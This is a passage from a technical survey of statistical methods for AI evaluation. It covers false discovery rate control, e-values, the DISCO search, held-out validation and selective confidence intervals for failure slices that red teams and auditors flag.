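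A list can also be too long. Five of the six properties that JANUS confirmed involve a long chain of lookups, and Repantis and colleagues treat them as one pattern. Their published rates allow a direct check, because they imply that 80 of the 160 questions had a long chain:

| Combination | Error rate | Error rate on the other long-chain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 57.5% |
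| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Two of the four combinations had lower error rates than the remaining long-chain questions. They looked bad only because the comparison group contained all the easy questions. An indirect question may make long chains harder, but a 15-point difference between two groups of 40 could easily be due to chance. Separately, among long-chain questions, the error rate was about 43% when the needed rows were near the end of their tables and about 88% when they were elsewhere.

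The redundant flags are not false discoveries, since each slice has a higher error rate than the rest. Fairness audits can also produce redundant flags. Cherian and Candès's COMPAS audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for unusually unreliable high-risk predictions, and these flags may all reflect one problem.

To group flags, an evaluator can put slices together when they share most of their failures, then take the simplest description in each group as the lead. For every other slice in the group, the evaluator checks whether the extra condition raises the failure rate inside the lead slice, and whether the slice's members outside the lead still fail more often than the reference. If neither is true, the evaluator can list the slice under the lead as a variant. If either is true, the slice may deserve its own entry, though these follow-up tests need their own correction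 or fresh data. The simplest description is also likely to be the most stable. When Repantis and colleagues split the same responses in 200 different ways, JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 splits but the triple combination in only 132.

Grouping flagged slices that reflect the same weakness can change the share of findings that are false. Suppose a list has ten flagged slices, of which nine are variants of one real weakness and one is a false flag. The false share is 10% before grouping and 50% after it, because only two findings remain and one is wrong. Controlling the FDR at 10% for slices therefore doesn't control it at 10% for distinct problems.

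To get a guarantee for distinct problems, the evaluator has to group the slices before looking at failures, using only which prompts the slices share. The evaluator then scans each group to get one p-value for its worst slice, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to those p-values. If 1,000 slices form 60 groups, the correction covers 60 tests, and each flag means that at least one slice in the group probably has a real problem. Groups that share prompts will still have correlated results, so the groups should overlap as little as possible.

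## Testing while the search is still running

The corrections described so far need a complete list of candidates before testing begins. Red teams, the people or programs that try to provoke failures, don't have such a list because they choose each test based on earlier results. If a chatbot gives reckless advice to users who mention gambling, a language model running the search might next try users who mention debt.

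Nobody knows in advance how many slices the search will test. Correcting for too many tests reduces the power to detect real failures, but an evaluator who corrects for too few has to stop early or give up the guarantee on false alarms.

The search will also return to slices that look promising, and repeated testing raises the false alarm rate even for a single slice. Suppose an evaluator tests a harmless slice at the 0.05 level, adds a new batch of responses, tests all the data again, and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false alarm is about 13% with five equal batches and 17% with ten. If the evaluator keeps adding batches indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain.

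*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that standard methods for choosing test cases as results come in still require a sampling plan fixed in advance, which a red team searching for the worst case doesn't have. The methods below relax that requirement, but a subgroup that a proposer describes after reading the failures still needs to be tested on fresh data.

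### Alpha-investing

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which tests slices one after another until it has found as many bad ones as the user wants. Because the number of tests isn't known in advance, Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a method by Foster and Stine that treats the permitted error as a budget.

The evaluator starts with a small budget, called "wealth", and risks part of it on each test. The evaluator loses that part if the test finds nothing, but a discovery adds to the budget for later tests. In an older method, alpha-spending, discoveries add nothing, so the budget only shrinks. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes alpha-spending as closely related to the Bonferroni correction.

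If α_j is the significance level for test j and ω is the payout, the wealth after the test is

$$W_j=\begin{cases}W_{j-1}+\omega & \text{if } p_j\le\alpha_j,\\[2pt] W_{j-1}-\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if } p_j>\alpha_j.\end{cases}$$

The evaluator can choose each level freely, using all earlier results, as long as the wealth never falls below zero. In this example, the initial wealth and the payout are both 0.10, and the evaluator always stakes half the current wealth:

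| Test | Wealth before | Significance level | p-value | Discovery? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.40 | No | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.20 | No | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.03 | No | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.125 |

A p-value of 0.03 counts as a discovery in the first test but not in the fourth, because by then two tests without discoveries have used up most of the budget. Benjamini-Hochberg at the same level, applied to all five p-values together, would flag the first, fourth and fifth slices. Alpha-investing therefore works best when the evaluator tests the most plausible slices first.

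Alpha-investing's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers the marginal false discovery rate rather than the ordinary FDR. The marginal rate is the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings plus a constant (here 1). Suppose nine out of ten audits report a single finding, which is false, and the tenth reports 91 real ones. The marginal rate is 0.9/(10 + 1), or about 8%, but the ordinary FDR is 90%, because everything reported in nine of the ten audits is false. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two rates can differ greatly when results vary a lot between audits. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two procedures, LOND and LORD, that control both.

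Foster and Stine's guarantee also requires each p-value to be valid regardless of what the earlier tests found. Slice Finder tests overlapping slices of one dataset, so this condition may not hold. Alpha-investing also does not correct for repeated looks at the same slice.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values allow evaluators to check the results repeatedly while the search is still running. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds, so it behaves like the money left after a series of fair bets.

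Suppose the null hypothesis is that a slice fails 2% of the time, and an evaluator bets one dollar that the true rate is 6%. Every failure multiplies the money by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and every acceptable response multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. If the failure rate really is 2%, the bettor breaks even on average, since

$$0.02\times\frac{0.06}{0.02}+0.98\times\frac{0.94}{0.98}=1.$$

If the slice fails more often than that, the money tends to grow. After 20 failures in 300 responses, one dollar has become about $30,000.

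If the null hypothesis holds, a bettor can't profit on average, so the probability that a $1 stake ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks and whatever makes them stop. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject a single hypothesis at the 0.05 level. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary p-values, which lose their validity if the decision to stop depends on the results.

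The drawback of this freedom is that the reciprocal of an e-value, though a valid p-value, is usually a weak one. For 20 failures in 300, the reciprocal is about 0.00003, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.000004.

A p-value from an ordinary test can also become an e-value through a formula called a calibrator. One common choice is

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where the evaluator fixes κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1 and leaves the money unchanged, while a p-value of 0.001 gives 15.8. If a second, independent batch also has a p-value of 0.001, the combined e-value is 15.8 × 15.8, or 250.

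Wang and Ramdas (2020) stress in *False discovery rate control with e-values* how useful this is when evidence arrives in stages. A first e-value of 3 is too small to report, but later experiments can build on it. It is hard to know what to do with a first p-value of 0.1. Multiplying e-values is valid only if the second would still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the first result. Two batches that reuse the same prompts don't meet this condition if the claim is about new prompts. Averaging e-values is always valid, but here the average would stay at 15.8.

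*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) adds that e-values remove the problem of looking many times but not the problem of looking in many places. A search of a thousand slices still needs a correction for the number of slices.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas devised a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k for which

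$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{m}{k\,q},$$

where q is the permitted FDR. It then flags the k slices with the largest e-values.

With 20 hypotheses and q = 0.10, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 20/0.10 = 200, so the slice with an e-value of 250 passes. If the evaluator had allowed for 40 hypotheses, the threshold would be 400 and the slice would fail. It would pass if a second slice also had an e-value of at least 200, because two discoveries among 40 hypotheses need only 200 each.

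As *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) observes, e-BH is the same as applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the reciprocals of the e-values. But the guarantee is stronger, because it holds however the slices overlap. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. Suppose the procedure flags R slices. Each false flag then adds 1/R to the false share of the list. Every flagged slice has an e-value of at least m/(Rq), which means that 1/R is no more than q/m times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most

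$$\frac{q}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless slices}} e_i .$$

Each harmless slice's e-value averages at most 1, and there are at most m such slices, so the whole expression averages at most q. The proof needs no assumption about dependence because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg is sensitive to dependence.

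When the e-values come only from calibrated p-values, Wang and Ramdas expect e-BH to be no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg in most cases. The advantages of e-BH are that it works for overlapping slices and for evidence that builds up over time.

### DISCO

The e-BH procedure still needs the number of hypotheses in advance, which an adaptive search can't supply. Using the final count is risky because it may depend on the results, while the proof treats it as a constant. For example, chance failures on a harmless slice might lead the search to use its remaining budget there. The search would then test fewer slices, and the lower count would make the harmless slice easier to report.

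Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way around this called DISCO. It looks for patterns in a model's behavior, not individual examples, and works as follows:

1. A language model writes a new hypothesis or picks an earlier one to test again.
2. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of queries, and the target model answers them.
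3. A statistical test, fixed before the hypothesis's first batch, gives a p-value. The calibrator turns it into an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
4. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that the search can't return to it, if the total has reached a preset ceiling or the hypothesis has used its maximum number of batches. In the main experiments, these limits were 50 and three batches.
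5. When the query budget runs out, e-BH runs with the number of hypotheses that the search actually tested.

The proposer receives the text of earlier hypotheses, the number of batches each has had, and a coarse bin for each running total, such as "between 0.99 and 50". It never receives the target model's answers. Totals of 2 and 45 fall in the same bin, so the exact total can't influence how many other hypotheses the search goes on to test. Madras and colleagues can therefore treat that number as fixed given the bins, and simulate the average total of a harmless hypothesis within a bin.

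The ceiling separates out the rare harmless hypotheses that get very lucky, and the limit on batches restricts their chances of doing so. With one bin below the ceiling and another above it, the resulting bound is

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le q\,A+M\,H.$$

Here A is the largest average total for harmless hypotheses that stay below the ceiling, M is the largest number of hypotheses the search could test, and H is the probability that a harmless hypothesis reaches the ceiling before it runs out of batches. With κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200, three batches and 30 hypotheses, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006. Running e-BH at 5% then guarantees an FDR of at most 5.2%. With more aggressive betting (κ = 0.2) and a ceiling of 50, the bound is 12%, so the evaluator would have to run e-BH at a stricter level.

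Finer bins give the proposer more information but weaken the bound. With three bins, κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 200, the bound is 28%, because a hypothesis in the upper of the two bins below the ceiling has a high average total even if it is harmless.

The proof also assumes that each response depends only on its own query, so the developer can't update the model during the search and a chatbot can't carry memories between queries. It further assumes that harmless hypotheses produce p-values with a known distribution, which won't hold for many safety slices. For example, a slice that fails 0.5% of the time, tested against a 2% tolerance, gives higher p-values than one exactly at the tolerance. For these cases, Madras and colleagues offer a simpler bound: q plus the number of hypotheses, M, divided by the ceiling. With 30 hypotheses, the second term adds 60 percentage points if the ceiling is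 50, but only one if it is 3,000. This bound is probably far too cautious, since higher p-values make false flags less likely.

### How the searches performed

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with five heuristic searches, in which a language model decides for itself which patterns are real, without a statistical test. Averaged over all tasks, the heuristic searches had FDRs of about 0.4 or higher. The researchers then added e-BH to each search, using half the query budget to find hypotheses and half to test them. The target was an FDR of 10%. The table shows three of the five searches and two methods that use e-values throughout:

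| Search | FDR, text tasks | True discoveries per run, text tasks | FDR, image tasks | True discoveries per run, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about its own behavior | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| The same with e-BH | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 3.1 | 51% | 3.7 |
| The same with e-BH | Under 1% | 2.6 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Investigator agent that keeps a research log | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
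| The same with e-BH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Loop similar to DISCO's, with a preset count | 1% | 4.4 | Under 1% | 4.1 |
| DISCO | Under 1% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Adding e-BH cut true discoveries by 36% on average across the five searches. DISCO more than made up for this, and the comparison with the preset count suggests that using the actual number of hypotheses helps. But on one image task, about mirror symmetry, DISCO made about one true discovery per run, fewer than the 2.3 made by the investigator agent without e-BH.

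Hiding information from the proposer did no obvious harm. Madras and colleagues also ran a version of DISCO that gave the proposer exact totals and details of the model's answers, which weakened the guarantee. The version with coarse bins made more true discoveries on average in all seven combinations of task and models, although several of the differences were tiny.

The five tasks searched for dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English, responses without hedging words, over-represented cat colors, images that showed too many right-handed people, and patterns that a model could reflect accurately. None of them concerned a safety failure. No list of the true patterns existed, so the researchers sent 100 new queries for each reported pattern and used the p-values from those queries to estimate the FDR. A real but small effect could fail this test. The new queries also came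 from the same kind of prompt generator, so passing doesn't show that a pattern holds for prompts written another way.

Rare failures would be much harder to detect with batches of 20 to 50 queries. If a slice fails 6% of the time, a batch of 30 contains about two failures. Against a 2% tolerance, two failures give a p-value of 0.12 and an e-value of 1.4 with κ = 0.5. The e-values from three such batches multiply to only about 3, but a lone discovery among 20 hypotheses needs an e-value of 200. Betting directly on each response, as in the earlier example, would reach that threshold after about 200 responses on average.

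Rare failures also make the formal guarantee more valuable. A simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 10, had an FDR of about 1% in the experiments with real models. But its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were sparse. A search for safety failures is probably more like those simulations, because most of its hypotheses will be wrong.

These results suggest that language models can propose useful ideas but are poor at judging them. The same kind of model that reported many false patterns when it judged its own ideas was productive when a statistical test made the decision.

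### Proposing on some prompts and testing on others

A simpler design has the language model write all its hypotheses from one set of prompts, then tests them on another set. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to find the side effects that a change to a model, such as fine-tuning, has on its behavior.

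The pipeline groups prompts by topic and splits each group in two, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same half. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of responses from the original and altered models and describes how they differ. A second language model receives this description and a single response from the held-out half, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the response fits each model. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the description has predictive value. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 corrects for the number of descriptions, which is known because each group gets one.

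The researchers examined three changes. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed:

| Change | Personality and values prompts (135 descriptions) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

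The fact-editing result is the best argument for open-ended proposals. One edit changed the place of a theater director's death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it more often endorsed dominance and justified harm. A standard yes-or-no test of personality and values showed almost no change. An evaluator would be unlikely to put Albanian politics on a fixed list of candidates.

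Pope and colleagues take the zero for Harry Potter as a sign that the pipeline doesn't report differences that aren't real. The result is reassuring, but nobody knows how many real differences there were to find, and with 400 scored responses per description, the test could miss small ones.

A description that passes may still be wrong in its details. In a controlled experiment, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, such as a Hindu believer, and ran the pipeline on prompts about other subjects. Almost 99% of the descriptions passed, but only 65% of the prompt groups produced one that identified the persona. The other groups usually produced descriptions of related but vaguer traits. The results also depend on the scoring model. For the edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set passed with one scoring model, but only 14 and 17 passed with two others.

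The pipeline can also steer later proposals away from themes it has already covered. It uses SAFFRON, a 2018 procedure, to decide provisionally which descriptions count. SAFFRON manages a budget much as alpha-investing does but controls the ordinary FDR. Each description costs about nine cents to write and test.

This design suits safety evaluators who want ideas from a language model without DISCO's restrictions. The proposer can read every response in its own half of the data because testing uses the other half. But Pope and colleagues study typical responses and warn that their pipeline may miss rare failures.

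### A language model against a scripted search

Planting known flaws in models lets researchers measure how many a proposer misses. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an implausible jump in risk.

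GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, without knowing which were flawed. It could see only the models' predictions for inputs it chose. For comparison, the researchers wrote a script that searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions and checked for the other two kinds of flaw.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the script found all 24 flaws. Both found every planted subgroup, and the language model missed only the reversal with the smallest effect. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so its 96% success rate is based on 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

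The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test. Most of these described real irregularities that were too small to pass or affected only some patients, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model being tested. Of the 55 reports about subgroups, 34 passed. At least 24 of those described the planted flaws, so no more than a third of the other subgroup reports passed.

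The ranking was more useful than the full list. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw ranked first. But a top-ranked problem is not evidence that a model is flawed. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the language model still listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those runs the top-ranked one was not in the model.

The script had advantages in this comparison. The researchers who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw they had planted, gave it a list of established risk factors, and used the same measures in the script as in the check on reported problems. The language model had no such list and devised its own search. But its prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show what it would find without that hint.

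The setting was also easier than a chatbot evaluation. The clinical models took 25 defined inputs and returned exact risk scores, so the auditor didn't have to estimate failure rates from random responses. When the attributes are in a table and the evaluator knows what kind of flaw to look for, the study gives no reason to prefer a language model to a script. A language model is more useful for proposing subgroups that no column describes, such as users who ask for medical advice on behalf of a friend.

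## Estimating how bad a flagged failure is

A developer deciding whether a flagged slice should delay a release needs to know how often the model fails on it. The observed failure rate that led to the flag is usually higher than the true rate, because a search for high failure rates tends to select slices whose results came out high by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose an evaluator flags every slice of 100 responses with at least 10 failures. A slice with a true failure rate of 6% will reach 10 failures about 8% of the time, and when it does, its observed rate will average 10.8%.

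The binomial distribution gives exact figures for other true rates:

| True failure rate | Chance of being flagged | Average observed rate when flagged | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true rate when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 6% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 78% |
| 10% | 55% | 12.2% | 96% |
| 15% | 94% | 15.4% | 98% |

The overstatement is largest for slices that were least likely to be flagged. An evaluator who sees 11 failures doesn't know which row applies, so they can't correct the estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

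The last column uses the standard exact confidence interval, which runs from 4.9% to 17.6% for 10 failures and from 6.4% to 20.0% for 12. Across all slices with a true failure rate of 6%, at least 95% of these intervals contain that rate. But most of the intervals that contain it come from slices with fewer than 10 failures, which the evaluator never reports. Among the flagged slices, only those with 10 or 11 failures have intervals that contain 6%.

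In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated the extreme case of reporting only the highest of many results. When the true values were all equal, ordinary 90% intervals for the highest result contained its true value less than 1% of the time. When one true value was far above the rest, the intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, because luck then had little effect on which result was highest.

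The same bias affects AI leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it inflated the top score on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales down the average excess to allow for the smaller samples and subtracts the result from the top score. When the models were ranked on half the tasks and rescored on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

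Corrections like this help on average, but a single corrected estimate can still be well off. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) corrects for selection in clinical trials and finds that the remaining bias is of the same order as the standard error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested shrinkage in loops that repeatedly keep the best-scoring candidate. With 16 test items, shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but errors in the estimated gain still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across individual settings.

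### Measuring the slice again

The simplest remedy is to estimate the failure rate from responses that were not used in the search. Chance failures that helped get the slice flagged don't affect the new estimate, so it is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval is valid. The search can be as informal as the evaluator likes, as long as the rule for membership in the slice is fixed and no prompt family appears in both the search data and the estimation data.

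If the fresh responses come from setting aside part of the existing data, the estimate loses precision. With a true failure rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.4 points for 100 responses and 3.4 points for 50. The search also has less data, so it misses more failures. Collecting new responses avoids both problems. Estimating a 6% failure rate to within three points takes about 240 independent responses.

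An evaluator who carries six slices forward still needs to correct for all six. A Bonferroni correction makes the intervals about 35% wider, and keeping their original width would require about 440 responses per slice instead of 240. Correcting for all 200 slices in a search would make the intervals 87% wider.

The winner's curse also returns if the evaluator reports only the worst of the six new estimates. If all six slices truly fail 6% of the time and each has 100 fresh responses, the highest observed rate will average 9.1%. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting all six estimates.

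Averaging over many random splits reduces the influence of any one split, but it changes what is being estimated. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated splits to evaluate prompts shortlisted by a tuning program. In each split, one part of the data is used to weight the prompts and the other part to score the weighted result. The average score estimates how well the selection rule performs on new data. For a slice search, the same method would estimate the average failure rate of whichever slices the search picks, which might be "Swahili and medicine" in one split and "Hausa and law" in the next.

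### Widening the intervals for the flagged slices

When new responses are unavailable, the evaluator can keep the original estimates and widen their intervals. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a way to do this in 2005. It controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If a search flags R of m slices and the evaluator accepts a false coverage rate of q, each flagged slice gets an interval with confidence level

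$$1-\frac{R\,q}{m}.$$

For six flagged slices out of 200 and q = 0.05, the confidence level is 1 − 6 × 0.05/200, or 99.85%. If all 200 slices had intervals at this level, 0.3 of them would miss the true value on average. Even if every miss fell among the six flagged slices, the share of wrong intervals would be 0.3/6, or 5%. This is only the intuition, because the number of flagged slices, R, depends on the data. The basic proof assumes independent estimates, so the guarantee is less certain for slices that share many responses.

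Under the normal approximation, the adjusted intervals are about 1.6 times as wide as ordinary ones. For 10 failures in 100, the exact interval widens from 4.9%–17.6% to about 2.9%–23%.

Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, argues that these intervals are wider than necessary. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, narrow them for searches that flag results in only one direction, such as a search for high failure rates. Their interval extends about as far as the Benjamini-Yekutieli interval on the side nearer the threshold and about as far as an ordinary interval on the other side. For 10 failures in 100, this would give an interval of roughly 2.9% to 17.6% for the failure rate.

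The guarantee is an average over the flagged slices, so coverage can be lower for the most striking ones. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) points out that the intervals miss too often for the highest-ranked results and too rarely for moderately ranked ones. Coverage is similarly uneven in the earlier example, where 99.85% intervals contain the true rate for 99.6% of flagged slices with a true rate of 6%, 90% of those at 4%, and none of those at 2%. Slices at 2% hardly ever reach 10 failures, so they barely affect the average, but when one does, the developer gets a badly wrong interval.

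### Conditioning on having been flagged

Conditional selective inference is designed so that, when a slice is flagged, the interval for its failure rate contains the true rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It does this by comparing the observed rate only with rates that would also have led to the slice being flagged. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) develops the general theory.

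Suppose a slice's observed rate follows a normal distribution around its true rate θ, with a known standard error σ, and the evaluator flags it if the observed rate exceeds c. Among flagged results, the distribution is a truncated normal, meaning a normal curve with everything below c removed. The probability of a rate of at least x is then

$$P(\text{rate}\ge x\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\theta}{\sigma}\right)},$$

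where Φ is the normal distribution function. The 95% interval contains every θ for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) uses the same construction for regression coefficients that an algorithm has selected.

The table applies it with a threshold of 9.5%, equivalent to 10 failures in 100, and a standard error of 3 points:

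| Observed rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10.1% to 21.9% | 9.2% to 21.9% |
| 12% | 6.1% to 17.9% | −1.9% to 17.7% |
| 10% | 4.1% to 15.9% | −56.5% to 14.1% |

A slice with an observed failure rate of 16% would probably have been flagged even if that rate had been somewhat lower, so conditioning on the flag changes little. A slice at 10% barely passed the threshold. If its true rate were 1%, it would almost never be flagged, but when it was, its observed rate would probably be just above the threshold, as it is here. The data therefore can't rule out a very low true rate. Since failure rates can't be negative, the interval can't extend below zero, and an exact calculation with counts gives 0% to 16.4%. Normal data have no such floor, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals can be infinitely wide on average.

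If the evaluator reports only the slice with the highest rate, the second-highest rate replaces c. The interval is then nearly ordinary when the gap between the two rates is large, but very wide when the gap is tiny.

Statisticians disagree about whether this stricter guarantee is worth the wider intervals. Simultaneous bounds, such as those from Cherian and Candès's fairness audits, also let an evaluator pick a slice after seeing the data, but their guarantee averages over good and bad picks. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect among others with none. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the search had picked a wrong candidate. Those are the cases where a safety team most needs to know that its estimate is unreliable. But an interval from 0% to 16% gives the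 team little to act on, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that averaging may be more realistic when conditioning leaves almost no information.

The method also requires an exact description of the selection rule and a different calculation for each rule. This is easy when the rule is a fixed threshold, but there is no usable formula for a language model that reads failures and suggests topics.

Data carving is a compromise between conditioning and a holdout set. The evaluator searches one part of the data, then estimates the failure rate from all of it, conditioning only on the slice having been flagged in the first part. This uses information that a plain split discards. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes an example in which carving rejects strictly more null hypotheses than splitting while still controlling the error rate. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple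 Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) shows that splitting is generally inefficient for familywise error control. Carving still requires a selection rule in a form the evaluator can condition on, and ready-made software is scarce.

### Double dipping in clusters

Clustering adds another difficulty because the data determine which responses belong to the slice as well as which slice to report. Using the same data to form and test a hypothesis is called double dipping.

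Whether this matters depends on what the algorithm saw. Suppose it groups prompts by their embeddings and never receives the responses or failure labels. If failures are unrelated to what the prompts mean, the labels are as random within these clusters as within groups chosen in advance. The evaluator can therefore test the clusters on the same responses' failure labels, under these conditions:

- The embeddings cover only the prompts. Refusals and harmful answers read differently, so clustering the responses would partly sort them by failure.
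- Nobody used failure labels to train the embedding model or to choose the number of clusters.
- The test treats prompt families as units and corrects for the number of clusters.

The worst cluster's observed rate still suffers from the winner's curse, so its size needs one of the remedies above.

When an algorithm uses failures to form clusters, as Domino does, a wider interval doesn't make a cluster's estimated failure rate reliable. Rerunning the algorithm on shuffled labels can show that a pattern exists, but not how often the model fails on that kind of prompt. To measure that, the evaluator needs a rule that assigns prompts to the cluster without using whether the model failed, and needs to apply it to responses that weren't used to form the clusters.

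*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) studies a related problem: testing whether two clusters differ in the features used to form them. An evaluator would face this problem if they clustered prompts by emotion and urgency scores, then tested whether one cluster was more emotional than another. The algorithm separates points with different scores, so the clusters differ even in random data. In simulations with 100 random points and no real groups, an ordinary test produced far too many small p-values.

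Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one half and assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbors. The test still failed because the assignment used the same features that were being tested. When the test is on failure labels, however, a new prompt's embedding can determine its cluster without using the label.

Their solution is to condition on the clusters. They take the observed distance d between the two cluster averages and imagine pushing the clusters together or pulling them apart, while keeping everything else fixed. For each distance, they check whether the algorithm would still find the same two clusters. If S is the set of distances at which it would, the p-value is

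$$p=P(D\ge d\mid D\in S),$$

where D is the distance that chance would produce between two groups fixed in advance. In one example, the observed distance was 4 and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances above 2.8, where an ordinary test would compare it with all distances from zero up.

The calculation assumes normally distributed features that share a known variance. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to testing one feature at a time, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) gains statistical power by adding randomness to the clustering.

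### How a holdout set wears out

A holdout set gives an unbiased estimate the first time someone uses it. If its results influence the next search or the next version of the model, later estimates from the same set can understate or overstate how bad a failure is.

A developer might read the failures, adjust the training data and test the new model version on the same prompts. Although the responses are new, the fix may work for those prompts and few others. Choosing the version with the lowest measured failure rate adds another bias. Suppose ten attempted fixes all leave the true failure rate at 10%, and each is tested on the same 200 prompts. If results vary independently across versions, the lowest measured rate will average just under 7%. Results on shared prompts usually rise and fall together, which makes the bias smaller.

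Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate an accuracy estimate. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes, so it no longer provided an independent test.

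Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can examine the search data freely and submit any quantity that is an average over examples. The program works as follows:

1. It compares the average in the search data with the average in the holdout set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the search-data average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
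3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to 50%. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal a discrepancy.

However, the formal guarantee requires about 69 million holdout examples to answer 1,000 questions within five percentage points at 95% confidence, allowing for ten discrepancies. A standard bound would require about 2,100 if all 1,000 questions were fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment than the proof needs, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

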